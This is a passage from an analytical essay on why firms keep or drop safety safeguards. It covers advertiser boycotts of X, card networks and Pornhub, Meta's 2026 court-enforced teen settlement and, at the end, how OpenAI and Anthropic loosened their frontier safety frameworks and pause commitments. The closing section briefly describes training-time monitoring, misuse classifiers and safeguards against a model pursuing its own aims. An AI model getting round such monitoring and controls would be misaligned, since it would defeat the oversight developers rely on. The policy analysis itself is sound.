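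X responded to advertisers mostly with tools to keep their advertisements away from posts containing words they had listed. These tools protect advertisers, as YouTube's 2017 rules did, but they do not make people who receive abuse on X any safer.

### X's lawsuit and what advertisers did next

In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, and several of its members. The association ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which set common standards for content advertisers wanted to avoid. X alleged that members had used these standards to organise an illegal boycott and withhold billions of dollars. X later added more defendants, who eventually included Mars, Unilever, Nestlé, Lego and Shell, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*.

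X lost in court but got much of what it wanted. The association suspended GARM within days of the lawsuit. In March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas dismissed the case, finding that even if X had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, it had not shown harm from reduced competition, which is the kind competition law covers (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). Yet the association settled with X in July and promised not to restart GARM (MediaPost, *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*, 2026).

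The US government has also made it riskier for advertisers to act together. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, let two of the largest advertising agencies merge on condition that they not agree with others to avoid platforms for political reasons. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and several states took action against what they called collusion among the country's largest advertising agencies.

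An individual advertiser can still decide where to spend its money. In March 2025 the research company Emarketer predicted that fear of Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, would help bring brands back and that X's advertising revenue would grow by 16.5% that year (Raw Story's *Market tracker expects brands' fear of Musk to boost X ad revenue*). Revenue actually grew by about 6%. X had also attracted more small and medium-sized businesses, which probably worry less than global brands about screenshots of their advertisements next to racist posts.

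Advertisers can therefore still hurt a platform financially, but they have less power to change its policies. Advertising supplied about 90% of Twitter's revenue in 2021. X's parent, SpaceX, took in $7.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shows strong growth in its first earnings report since going public*, so X's advertising was less than 5% of SpaceX's revenue. Meta has too many advertisers for them to have much power over it. More than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook in July 2020, but its 100 largest advertisers had supplied only about 6% of its advertising revenue the year before. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, Emarketer still expected its US advertising revenue to grow by about 11% that year.

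Advertiser pressure probably works best when a platform depends on a few large advertisers, can satisfy them at little cost, and has managers who want the advertisers' money more than they object to the demand. YouTube met the last two conditions in 2017. X did not meet the last one under Musk, who publicly and crudely told departing advertisers to go away.

### Pornhub and the card companies

Payment companies can act much faster, because a website has few alternatives to them. Visa and Mastercard run the networks that carry most card payments outside China, and a site that loses both can hardly take cards at all. What happened at Pornhub in December 2020 took ten days:

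- On 4 December the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described how the site hosted videos of child sexual abuse and rape. Visa and Mastercard soon said they were investigating.
- On 8 December Pornhub limited uploads to verified users and stopped most downloads.
- On 10 December Mastercard ended card payments on the site, and Visa suspended them.
- On 14 December Pornhub took down every video from an unverified user, which removed most of its more than 13 million videos.

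Pornhub announced the upload limit before the card companies stopped handling its payments, so the prospect of losing them, along with the publicity, may have been enough to prompt the limit. The mass removal came after the card companies had left and was a much larger sacrifice, since Pornhub lost most of its library. It did not persuade them to return.

The upload limit was a friction-adding safeguard. It made it harder for an anonymous person to post a video of someone else's abuse, but verifying the uploader does not show that everyone in the video consented. For example, GirlsDoPorn, whose operators were convicted of sex trafficking, had been an official Pornhub partner until 2019. Mastercard later made its demands more specific, requiring banks from October 2021 to confirm that adult sites checked the age, identity and consent of the people shown and reviewed material before publishing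 it. This requirement gave sites a reason to keep their safeguards after the scandal had faded.

The card companies also limited how much business they would give up. They continued to process payments for advertising on Pornhub until August 2022, stopping days after a federal judge refused to dismiss Visa from a lawsuit brought by a woman who had appeared in an abuse video as a child. The harm on the site had been public knowledge for more than a year and a half, but the ruling raised Visa's own legal risk.

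### OnlyFans reverses in six days

On 19 August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October. It said it had to satisfy its banking partners and the companies that paid its creators. On 25 August it suspended the plan, saying it had secured the assurances it needed.

Tim Stokely, then chief executive of OnlyFans, told the Financial Times that banks had rejected payments to creators and closed the accounts of sex workers. Axios had reported that the company was struggling to find investors willing to back a pornography business, which was another possible motive, but Stokely denied that this was the reason. OnlyFans never said which banks had given it assurances or what those assurances were, so it may also have retreated because its creators were furious and threatened to leave.

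Under the keep-or-drop rule, the ban would have cost OnlyFans an enormous amount, since explicit content produced most of its business. Only the risk of being unable to pay its creators could outweigh that. Once the banks removed this threat, or OnlyFans decided the threat was less serious than it had feared, it had no other reason to keep the ban, which never took effect. A funder can therefore change a company's policy within days, but the change may last only as long as the pressure does.

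### Whose interests funders protect

Critics object that funders protect their own reputations rather than users. OnlyFans's planned ban supports this objection, because it would have applied to consenting adults as much as to victims of abuse. Pornhub's verified performers also lost card income after card companies cut off the site, although the site had already checked their identities.

Pornhub made a related complaint, pointing out that Facebook had reported 84 million instances of child sexual abuse material over three years, while the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for such material, had found 118 on Pornhub. The comparison is misleading because Facebook's figure came from automated detection on a much larger service, while the charity's was the number its analysts had come across. But Pornhub had a point about unequal treatment, since no card company threatened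 to cut off Facebook, which would have been a far more expensive customer to lose.

A safeguard can be useful even when the motive behind it is selfish. The comment ban on children's videos protected children whatever Disney's reasons were. The weakness of relying on funders is that they respond to harm that could embarrass them. They may overlook serious harm that stays private and may press a firm to remove lawful material only because it is embarrassing.

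### Earnings forecasts and injuries at work

Shareholders put a different kind of pressure on firms. Analysts forecast the earnings of each large listed company, and a firm that falls short by even a cent a share can lose much of its market value. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether managers neglect safety when they are trying to meet these forecasts.

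Caskey and Ozel used injury records that US workplaces gave to the federal safety regulator from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms (Metroforensics, 2017). They compared firms that met or just beat the forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably, because firms that land just above a forecast are more likely to have done something unusual to reach it.

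These firms had an injury rate about 12% higher than the others, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. If strong demand, rather than pressure from investors, had made workers busier, firms that comfortably beat their forecasts should also have had more injuries, but they did not. Madsen similarly found that airlines had the most accidents when they were very close to their profit targets.

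The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where employers pay more compensation for injuries, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, somebody penalises the firm for injuries. The keep-or-drop rule predicts this pattern, since a higher b or H can offset a temporary rise in v.

Attention from the stock market may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where the firm's own governance was weak. Their managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may improve safety in general by watching a firm closely, even if managers are tempted to cut corners when they can only just meet a particular forecast.

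### Firms that are short of money

Lenders and a shortage of cash can have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 2,251 listed US firms from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for trends in its industry and state. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by about 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average. Injury rates were related to past debt but not to future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

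Growing firms may both borrow more and have more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three:

- A 2004 law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits.
- Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008. Injuries rose at firms with a lot of debt to repay at that moment.
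- Oil prices rose and fell sharply. When they rose, injuries fell at workplaces that belonged to oil companies but didn't produce oil.

For equal changes in cash flow, the estimated effects on injuries ranged from about 8% to 12%. None of the three tests is conclusive. Injury trends already differed between the two groups of firms before the credit crisis, and the oil test relied on 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But unrelated flaws are unlikely to have produced similar results in all three tests.

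Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a higher injury rate predicted a lower company value. If injuries lowered company value, firms that were short of cash were cutting safety measures that would have paid for themselves. This could happen because safety measures cost money now and pay off slowly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after firms broke the conditions of their loans. Breaking those conditions gives lenders more power to demand savings.

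Injuries still fell after the private equity buyouts in Cohn and Wardlaw's later study, probably because the relief from having to meet quarterly forecasts outweighed the burden of interest on the extra debt.

### From workers to users

No comparable research exists on platform users, partly because employers must log injuries, while platforms keep no public log of harm. There is some evidence that a shortage of money can affect people outside the firm, such as customers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies finding that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products.

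Earnings pressure could well affect users more than workers, because harm to a user usually costs a platform less than an injury costs an employer, and users have no union. Dropping a safeguard that slows users down can also increase activity immediately, while cutting safety training only saves the money spent on it.

The financing results probably apply less well to platforms, because the effects were stronger in industries that rely on physical equipment and the largest platforms have plenty of cash. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, since we can't use a 12% rise in injuries to estimate how many more teenagers would receive unwanted messages.

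Platforms do resemble factories in that the benefits of safety arrive late. *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024) describes experiments in which Meta withheld protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of those users became less active or left, while users with the strongest protections became more active over time. Motyl and Ellingson both work on platform safety and give no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. But if the benefit takes two years to appear, a manager worried about this quarter's results will not count it.

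### From venture capital to retained profit

A successful technology company's main source of money often changes over its life. At first it is venture capital, from funds that buy shares in young companies. A typical fund expects most of its companies to fail and relies on a few that grow enormously. It therefore places a very high value on growth (a high v) and gains little from a safeguard that makes one company slightly less likely to have a scandal. H is also limited, because a start-up worth $20 million can't lose more than that, even if it does $1 billion of damage. The rule predicts that start-ups will adopt few expensive safeguards unless their founders want them or their customers demand them. But venture investors may wait years for profit, so a start-up can still adopt a safeguard that reduces revenue without slowing growth.

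A stock-market listing gives the company more to lose, so H rises. It also brings quarterly forecasts, which raise v most when the company is about to narrowly miss one. In July 2018 Facebook's shares fell by 19% in a day, wiping out about $119 billion of its market value, after the company warned of slower growth and rising costs, including spending on safety and security. Facebook still kept hiring safety staff. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes, so shareholders could sell their shares but not replace him.

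The evidence that listing on a stock exchange changes how a firm behaves is stronger than the evidence that it makes a firm less safe. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that planned to list but withdrew, often because the market happened to fall. The companies that listed later produced patents that were less original, and many of their best inventors left. Listing also forces a company to publish more. X disclosed almost nothing about its finances while it was private, and outsiders learned how much advertising it had lost only when SpaceX prepared to list.

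A company that earns enough can eventually pay for its growth from the profit it keeps instead of paying out, as Google and Meta have done for years. It can afford safeguards that a firm short of cash would cut, and it can ignore a boycott that a smaller firm would have to take seriously. H may be large in dollars but seldom threatens the company's survival. The value it places on activity then depends mostly on the targets its managers set. Meta was already highly profitable when Instagram's growth team objected to private accounts for teenagers, so having plenty of money did not by itself lower v.

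Not every company follows this order. Twitter was listed, then private and heavily in debt, and now, as X, it is part of SpaceX, which is listed. SpaceX's investors mostly care about rockets, satellites and AI, so a bad quarter for X's advertising puts much less pressure on Musk than it once put on Twitter's managers.

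## Safeguards restored by courts and law

A firm that voluntarily restores a safeguard after an incident can drop it again once the pressure eases. Facebook brought back several break-glass measures after the attack on the US Capitol and had ended at least one of them by the end of that month, without breaking any promise. In the keep-or-drop rule, a firm that drops a voluntary safeguard faces consequences only if harm follows and somebody holds the firm responsible. If a court ordered the safeguard, the firm can be penalized for dropping it even if nobody is hurt. This legal duty keeps p × H high after a scandal has faded, as long as somebody is checking and the duty has not expired.

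The largest example so far is Meta's settlement with most US states. A federal court entered it on 26 August 2026 as a consent judgment, which means the court can enforce it.

### How Meta came to settle

The states sued in October 2023. They alleged that Meta had misled the public about the dangers of Instagram and Facebook to young people and had illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta denied it. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), in which both sides asked the court to approve the deal, describes more than two years of negotiations, so no single event in 2026 produced the settlement. But Meta's legal position got worse that year:

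- On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded $6 million.
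- On 6 August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month.
- On 18 August the states' own trial opened in Oakland, California.

The Oakland jury was hearing four states' claims, and the trial was due to last through October, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta signed the agreement on 25 August, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified.

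*Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion. A 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $14 billion, more than the $12.2 billion that Meta guaranteed to pay. Meta probably exaggerated the danger, since a defendant has reasons to make a claim look absurd, but a far smaller risk could still have justified settling. The likely cost of continuing as before, H, had risen, while there is no sign that teenagers' time had become less valuable to Meta.

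### What Meta must do

PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, gives the most detailed account of the agreement. These are the agreement's main restrictions for users under 18 in the participating states and territories.

| Safeguard | What Meta must do by default | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop access after two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined | Five years |
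| Night block | Stop access from midnight to 6am | Five years |
| School hours | Mute notifications from 8am to 3pm on weekdays, 15 August to 15 June | Ten years |
| Prompts | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, with a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use | Ten years, by Meta's account |
| Like counts | Hide them | Ten years |
| Age checks | Assess the age of every user, adults included | Ten years |

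Messaging is exempt from the first three. The daily limit also excludes videos at least 22 minutes long. Only a parent who supervises the account can loosen the daily limit, and the parent must choose to do so for a day, a week, 30 days or indefinitely. The duration of the prompts is less certain than that of the other measures, because the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) groups the prompts with the five-year limits.

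Several of these terms restore protections that Instagram had earlier rejected or made opt-in, including hidden like counts and automatic reminders to pause. Others make voluntary policies mandatory. Meta (2026) said it would continue to make teenagers' accounts private by default and to ban teenagers from using cosmetic-surgery filters.

The five-year period starts when Meta has introduced both the daily limit and the night block, or in late February 2027, whichever comes first. Meta could therefore drop both by early 2032 unless its rivals accept similar limits.

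### The auditor's powers

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose an independent auditor, which Meta pays. The auditor can question staff and examine raw data and internal documents, except those covered by legal privilege. It reports to the states every year. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval for the plan.

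The auditor cannot fine Meta, and its other recommendations are not binding. A state that wants to force a change must go back to court. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the courts can modify and enforce the terms, and that the agreement gives private individuals no new right to enforce it. The audit also does not cover Meta's promise not to mislead the public about its safety features for teenagers.

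The auditor's work ends after the fifth annual report, probably in 2032. The daily limit and the night block expire at about the same time, but the ten-year terms would then run for about four more years without an independent check. The guaranteed payments won't deter a breach in those years, because Meta owes them whether or not it follows the rules. Deterrence would depend on the states being willing to return to court.

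### The terms that depend on rivals

Part of the agreement is a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose strength or duration depends on what rivals do. It works as follows:

1. **Rivals accept similar duties.** Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under the stricter limits described in the next step. So must any new service that meets a threshold of five million American teenage users a month and 30 minutes of average daily use. A company can sign a binding agreement with a state, become subject to a law, or adopt the limits voluntarily and have an auditor certify them. It must also accept age checks at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of audits.
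2. **Meta's limits tighten.** The daily limit becomes one hour on each app, and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. Both now last for the full ten years, as long as the rivals' duties remain in force.
3. **Rivals match the money.** Any of the three named rivals that makes more than $10 billion a year in profit must also owe a state at least as much as Meta's conditional payment to that state. A settlement with a group of states can meet the same condition.
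4. **Meta pays the rest.** The state then receives its conditional instalments, including those for earlier years. If the conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

Public accounts differ on which rivals count. Meta's announcement names only TikTok and YouTube, while Connecticut's adds Snapchat, which Snap owns. The agreement requires all three to adopt the limits. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* offers the likely explanation that the matching payment applies only above the $10 billion threshold. Snap's profits are far below that threshold.

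The reported totals also differ, from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The agreement's payment schedules, as PPC Land sets them out, give these amounts:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to 51 states and other jurisdictions | $11.66bn | $5.02bn |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08bn | None |
| Older claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46bn | None |
| Total | $12.19bn | $5.02bn |

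The maximum is therefore about $17.2 billion, of which 29% depends on rivals. The lowest reported figure counts only the instalments. Meta seems to have reached its figure of $18 billion by adding a separate deal with Texas to the instalments and leaving out the other two payments. ComplexDiscovery puts the Texas deal at $1.05 billion, rising to $1.335 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept the same terms. Adding the Texas deal to the instalments gives $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, exactly the amounts Meta announced.

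Meta argues that rivals should be involved because teenagers who reach a limit on one app will move to another. If so, a limit on Instagram alone would protect them less than it appears to. It would also cost Meta more than a limit that every rival shared, as the keep-or-drop rule predicts. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) point out in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the arrangement could benefit Meta by pushing rivals into the same rules while leaving Meta's own recommendation business largely intact.

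The condition is hard to meet, because a single holdout would keep Meta's limits at the weaker level and save the company $5 billion. The stricter limits would also affect teenagers unevenly. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half of the daily allowance, while one who splits the time equally between Instagram and Facebook could still have two hours.

Another clause could weaken the existing safeguards, including Instagram's. If a state gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms on age checks, time limits or accountability, it must make Meta's terms at least as favourable. For the first two years, Meta must also extend to the participating states any stricter time limits it agrees with another state.

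Gioino contrasts the deal with the 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies, which reduced the companies' payments if they lost market share to firms that had not signed. She calls Meta's clause the reverse of this, but under both agreements a company that signs pays less if its rivals stay out. The tobacco companies had to lose customers to get the reduction, whereas Meta keeps the conditional money even if it loses no teenagers to TikTok.

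### What has happened since August

It is too early to know whether the safeguards work. The agreement took effect on 27 August. The first payments were due by late September and the choice of auditor by late October. Meta has until late December to introduce the prompts and a feed without personalised recommendations, until late February 2027 for the daily limit and night block, and until August 2027 for the full system of age checks.

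The rivals do not seem to have joined. In November, AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described the $18 billion, including Texas, as an amount Meta would "potentially" pay. Meta also faces lawsuits from individuals and school districts, whose claims the states could not settle.

### Objections to the settlement

The age checks affect the most people. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects that Meta will have to assess adults to find teenagers, and will treat new users as teenagers if they are not assessed within 14 days of opening an account. Kosseff (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal* that collecting data for these checks threatens people's ability to speak anonymously. The agreement requires Meta to delete most of the data within a "reasonable period" after determining a user's age, but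 does not define that period.

The other protections need some kind of age check to work, because so many teenagers have registered as adults that restrictions based on stated ages would miss a large part of the group they were meant for. The commercial age checks Meta uses may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15, and 10% of those aged 16 and 17, for adults. Meta's own methods have looser limits for both groups in the first year, and the limit for the younger group stays looser after that, at 5%. But there is no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers, although those adults can appeal. This gives Meta a reason to restrict adults when it is unsure of their age, and the need to protect teenagers doesn't justify leaving that error unlimited.

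Kosseff also accuses the states of using a lawsuit to obtain restrictions that they could not constitutionally impose by law. A federal appeals court had already blocked a California rule on showing like counts to minors. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), shares some of his concerns about speech but thinks the constitutional questions are largely closed because Meta agreed to the terms. Meta's consent makes these safeguards harder to challenge than a law would be. But because the terms depend on consent, the states may struggle to get them from a rival that chooses to fight in court.

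Other critics think the settlement relies too heavily on parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should design safe products instead of depending on parents to police their children. Her objection fits the controls on recommendations and autoplay, which change nothing until a teenager or parent uses them, better than it fits the daily limit, the night block and hidden likes, which protect teenagers even if their parents do nothing. EFF adds that teenagers who want looser limits must let a parent see the usernames of people who message them, which could be dangerous for those with an abusive parent.

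The recommendation system is the largest omission. By default, Instagram will still show each teenager posts chosen to hold their attention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, welcomes the default time limits but says that expecting young people to opt in to a safer feed is known not to work. Instagram's experience with optional hidden likes supports this. Meta must offer teenagers the alternative, a chronological feed, every 90 days without favouring either answer, which may help. But Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that users dislike such feeds and may not be better off with them.

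The settlement's two-hour daily limit reduces the time that teenagers spend with recommendations. Meta still has a strong commercial reason to make those two hours as absorbing as possible, and the exemption for long videos gives it a reason to promote videos of 22 minutes or more.

The public may learn little about the results. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, including any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. But a summary can confirm that Meta introduced a prompt without showing whether teenagers used the app less. Most of what outsiders know about Instagram's earlier decisions comes from leaks and lawsuits, and Meta's settlement ended a trial that was producing more of this evidence.

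### X's reporting option in the European Union

Meta's limits haven't started, so they can't yet show how a firm behaves with and without a legal duty. A decision by X allows a small comparison. In September 2023, the research group Reset.Tech Australia reported that X had removed the option to report political misinformation everywhere except the European Union. X, then called Twitter, had begun testing the option in 2021 in Australia, South Korea and the United States. Australians lost it a few weeks before a national referendum. Users outside the EU could still report hateful or violent posts.

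The law explains the difference better than Elon Musk's beliefs or the company's finances, because X had the same owner, debts and basic product in both places. In late August 2023 the largest platforms had become subject to the EU's Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. X had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation that May, so it was not simply more willing to co-operate in Europe.

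Australia had only a voluntary industry code. In November 2023, the body that ran the code removed X as a signatory for failing to give the public a way to report misinformation. Expulsion was the strongest penalty available, and it also ended X's commitment to provide a way to report. In the keep-or-drop rule, H was close to zero in Australia and potentially very large in the EU.

This is only one decision by one company, and X did not explain it publicly. The Act requires a way to report illegal content and makes the largest platforms assess and reduce risks to elections, but it doesn't specifically require an option for reporting political misinformation, much of which is legal. X may have kept the option as a precaution while regulators were watching.

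The option to report misinformation did not guarantee users protection, since X could receive a report and do nothing. Before Musk bought the company, Yoel Roth said that only about 10% of misinformation reports in the test were actionable, compared with 20% to 30% for other policies. X may have had a reasonable case for removing the option, but that case applied in the EU too, so it cannot explain why X kept the option there.

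### Does legal duty replace good judgement?

Platformer complained that European law had turned trust and safety into compliance work, so that people whose job was to reduce harm now spend their time satisfying auditors, and that this left companies free to relax elsewhere. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, made a related argument about compliance work in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), warning that regulation favours the parts of moderation that are easy to standardise and count.

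Meta's settlement has several terms of this kind. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. A response sent in time would count towards that target even if it were wrong. Meta is also presumed to comply with the accuracy rules if it uses a certified commercial age check under the agreed conditions, but not if it uses its own technology, even if that turns out to be more accurate.

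These drawbacks are real, but companies did not always use good judgement when they were free to decide. Instagram made its reminder to take a break optional, and hardly any teenagers used it. A prompt that Meta adds only to satisfy an auditor will at least reach the rest. Compliance rules can divert a safety team from problems that no law covers. This does the most harm where the team is capable and has enough influence to act, and less where the company was already rejecting its advice.

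The other claim is that a legal duty in one place encourages companies to relax safeguards elsewhere. X's removal of its reporting option in Australia but not in Europe fits this claim, but the company had been cutting safety work worldwide since Musk's takeover, ten months before the European duties began. X might well have removed the option everywhere without the law, in which case the law preserved it in Europe and did not cause its removal in Australia.

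A law can also improve protection outside the country that passes it. In the months before Britain's children's code took effect in September 2021, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all strengthened their default settings for teenagers and applied many of the changes well beyond Britain. They had other reasons to act, including pressure in the US, but a company may also find it simpler to run one version of a product than several. It is more likely to limit a safeguard to the places that require it when the safeguard is expensive and easy to switch off by location. Australia bans children under 16 from having social media accounts, while 13-year-olds in the US can still open them. PPC Land reports that Meta had removed 756,000 accounts in Australia by August 2026.

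Meta's new limits will test this within one country. From late February 2027, teenagers in Georgia will have a two-hour daily limit by default. Florida did not join the settlement, so Meta can decide whether teenagers there have one too.

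## AI developers' commitments to test and pause

Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use after years of lawsuits over harm that had already happened. AI developers have instead promised in advance to hold back a product if their tests suggest it could be dangerous. They make these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, adopted frameworks in 2023 and later loosened them.

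### What a framework requires

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer must add particular safeguards before releasing the model. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer may have to add safeguards before training the model any further.

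Testing takes time and can delay a release. Safeguards block some uses of a model, sometimes including legitimate ones. Monitoring a model while it trains uses computing power, and OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The strongest measure is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model unless the developer can meet stated safety conditions. In the keep-or-drop rule, g is usually a few per cent for a platform safeguard, but a pause can stop work on a company's next product altogether while its rivals continue.

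The benefits of safeguards are even harder to measure at AI developers than at social platforms, because the worst harms have not happened. Anthropic (2026) gives biological weapons as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, though the evidence is still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

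### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made its first large promise in July 2023, when it said that a new team would get 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI also needs computing power to train and sell its models, so keeping the promise would leave less for growth. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received its share. OpenAI had set no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not easily tell when it had fallen behind.

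OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk in four areas, including cyberattacks and persuasion, and release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. If the risk after safeguards was "critical", OpenAI would stop developing the model.

OpenAI rewrote these rules in April 2025. The 2023 version rated the risk left after safeguards, while the new one rates a model's abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a model with "High" ability is released, and requires them during development too for a model with "Critical" ability. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model with good enough safeguards. The change was therefore smaller than suggested by Goldman and Kahn (2025), who reported in *OpenAI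 updated its safety framework* that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

In a more important change, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

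Two of these conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival sells a model that helps people attack computer networks, a second such model may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could easily meet the condition on overall risk in the situation the clause covers. A promise to be more protective than the rival could require very little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is more useful because outsiders would know when OpenAI lowered its standards.

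OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher at Brookings and other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that this ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Another safety researcher thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, noticed that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models adjusted with extra training) and had not advertised the change.

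In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity ability, which led to a dispute over the wording of its framework. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

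### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

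Anthropic then made several smaller changes, which it lists in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

- In October 2024 it doubled one of the maximum intervals between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
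- On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that novices were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it than by stealing it.

This last change narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, activated ASL-3 for the first time and had to meet that standard. Each change had a plausible reason, but together they resemble the gradual drift that Rasmussen described.

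Even so, ASL-3 was a real safeguard and a real burden on the company. Anthropic adopted it because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and did not wait for proof that the risk was high. It ran classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers, and it limited how fast data could leave its network to make its model harder to steal. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, describes the work this took in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, make them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers who were wrongly blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partners who sell Claude to follow the same rules. He believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to such misuse without something much like the policy. Anthropic called the overall burden reasonable.

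In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

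### What the timing shows

| Date | Decision | Events around it |
|---|---|---|
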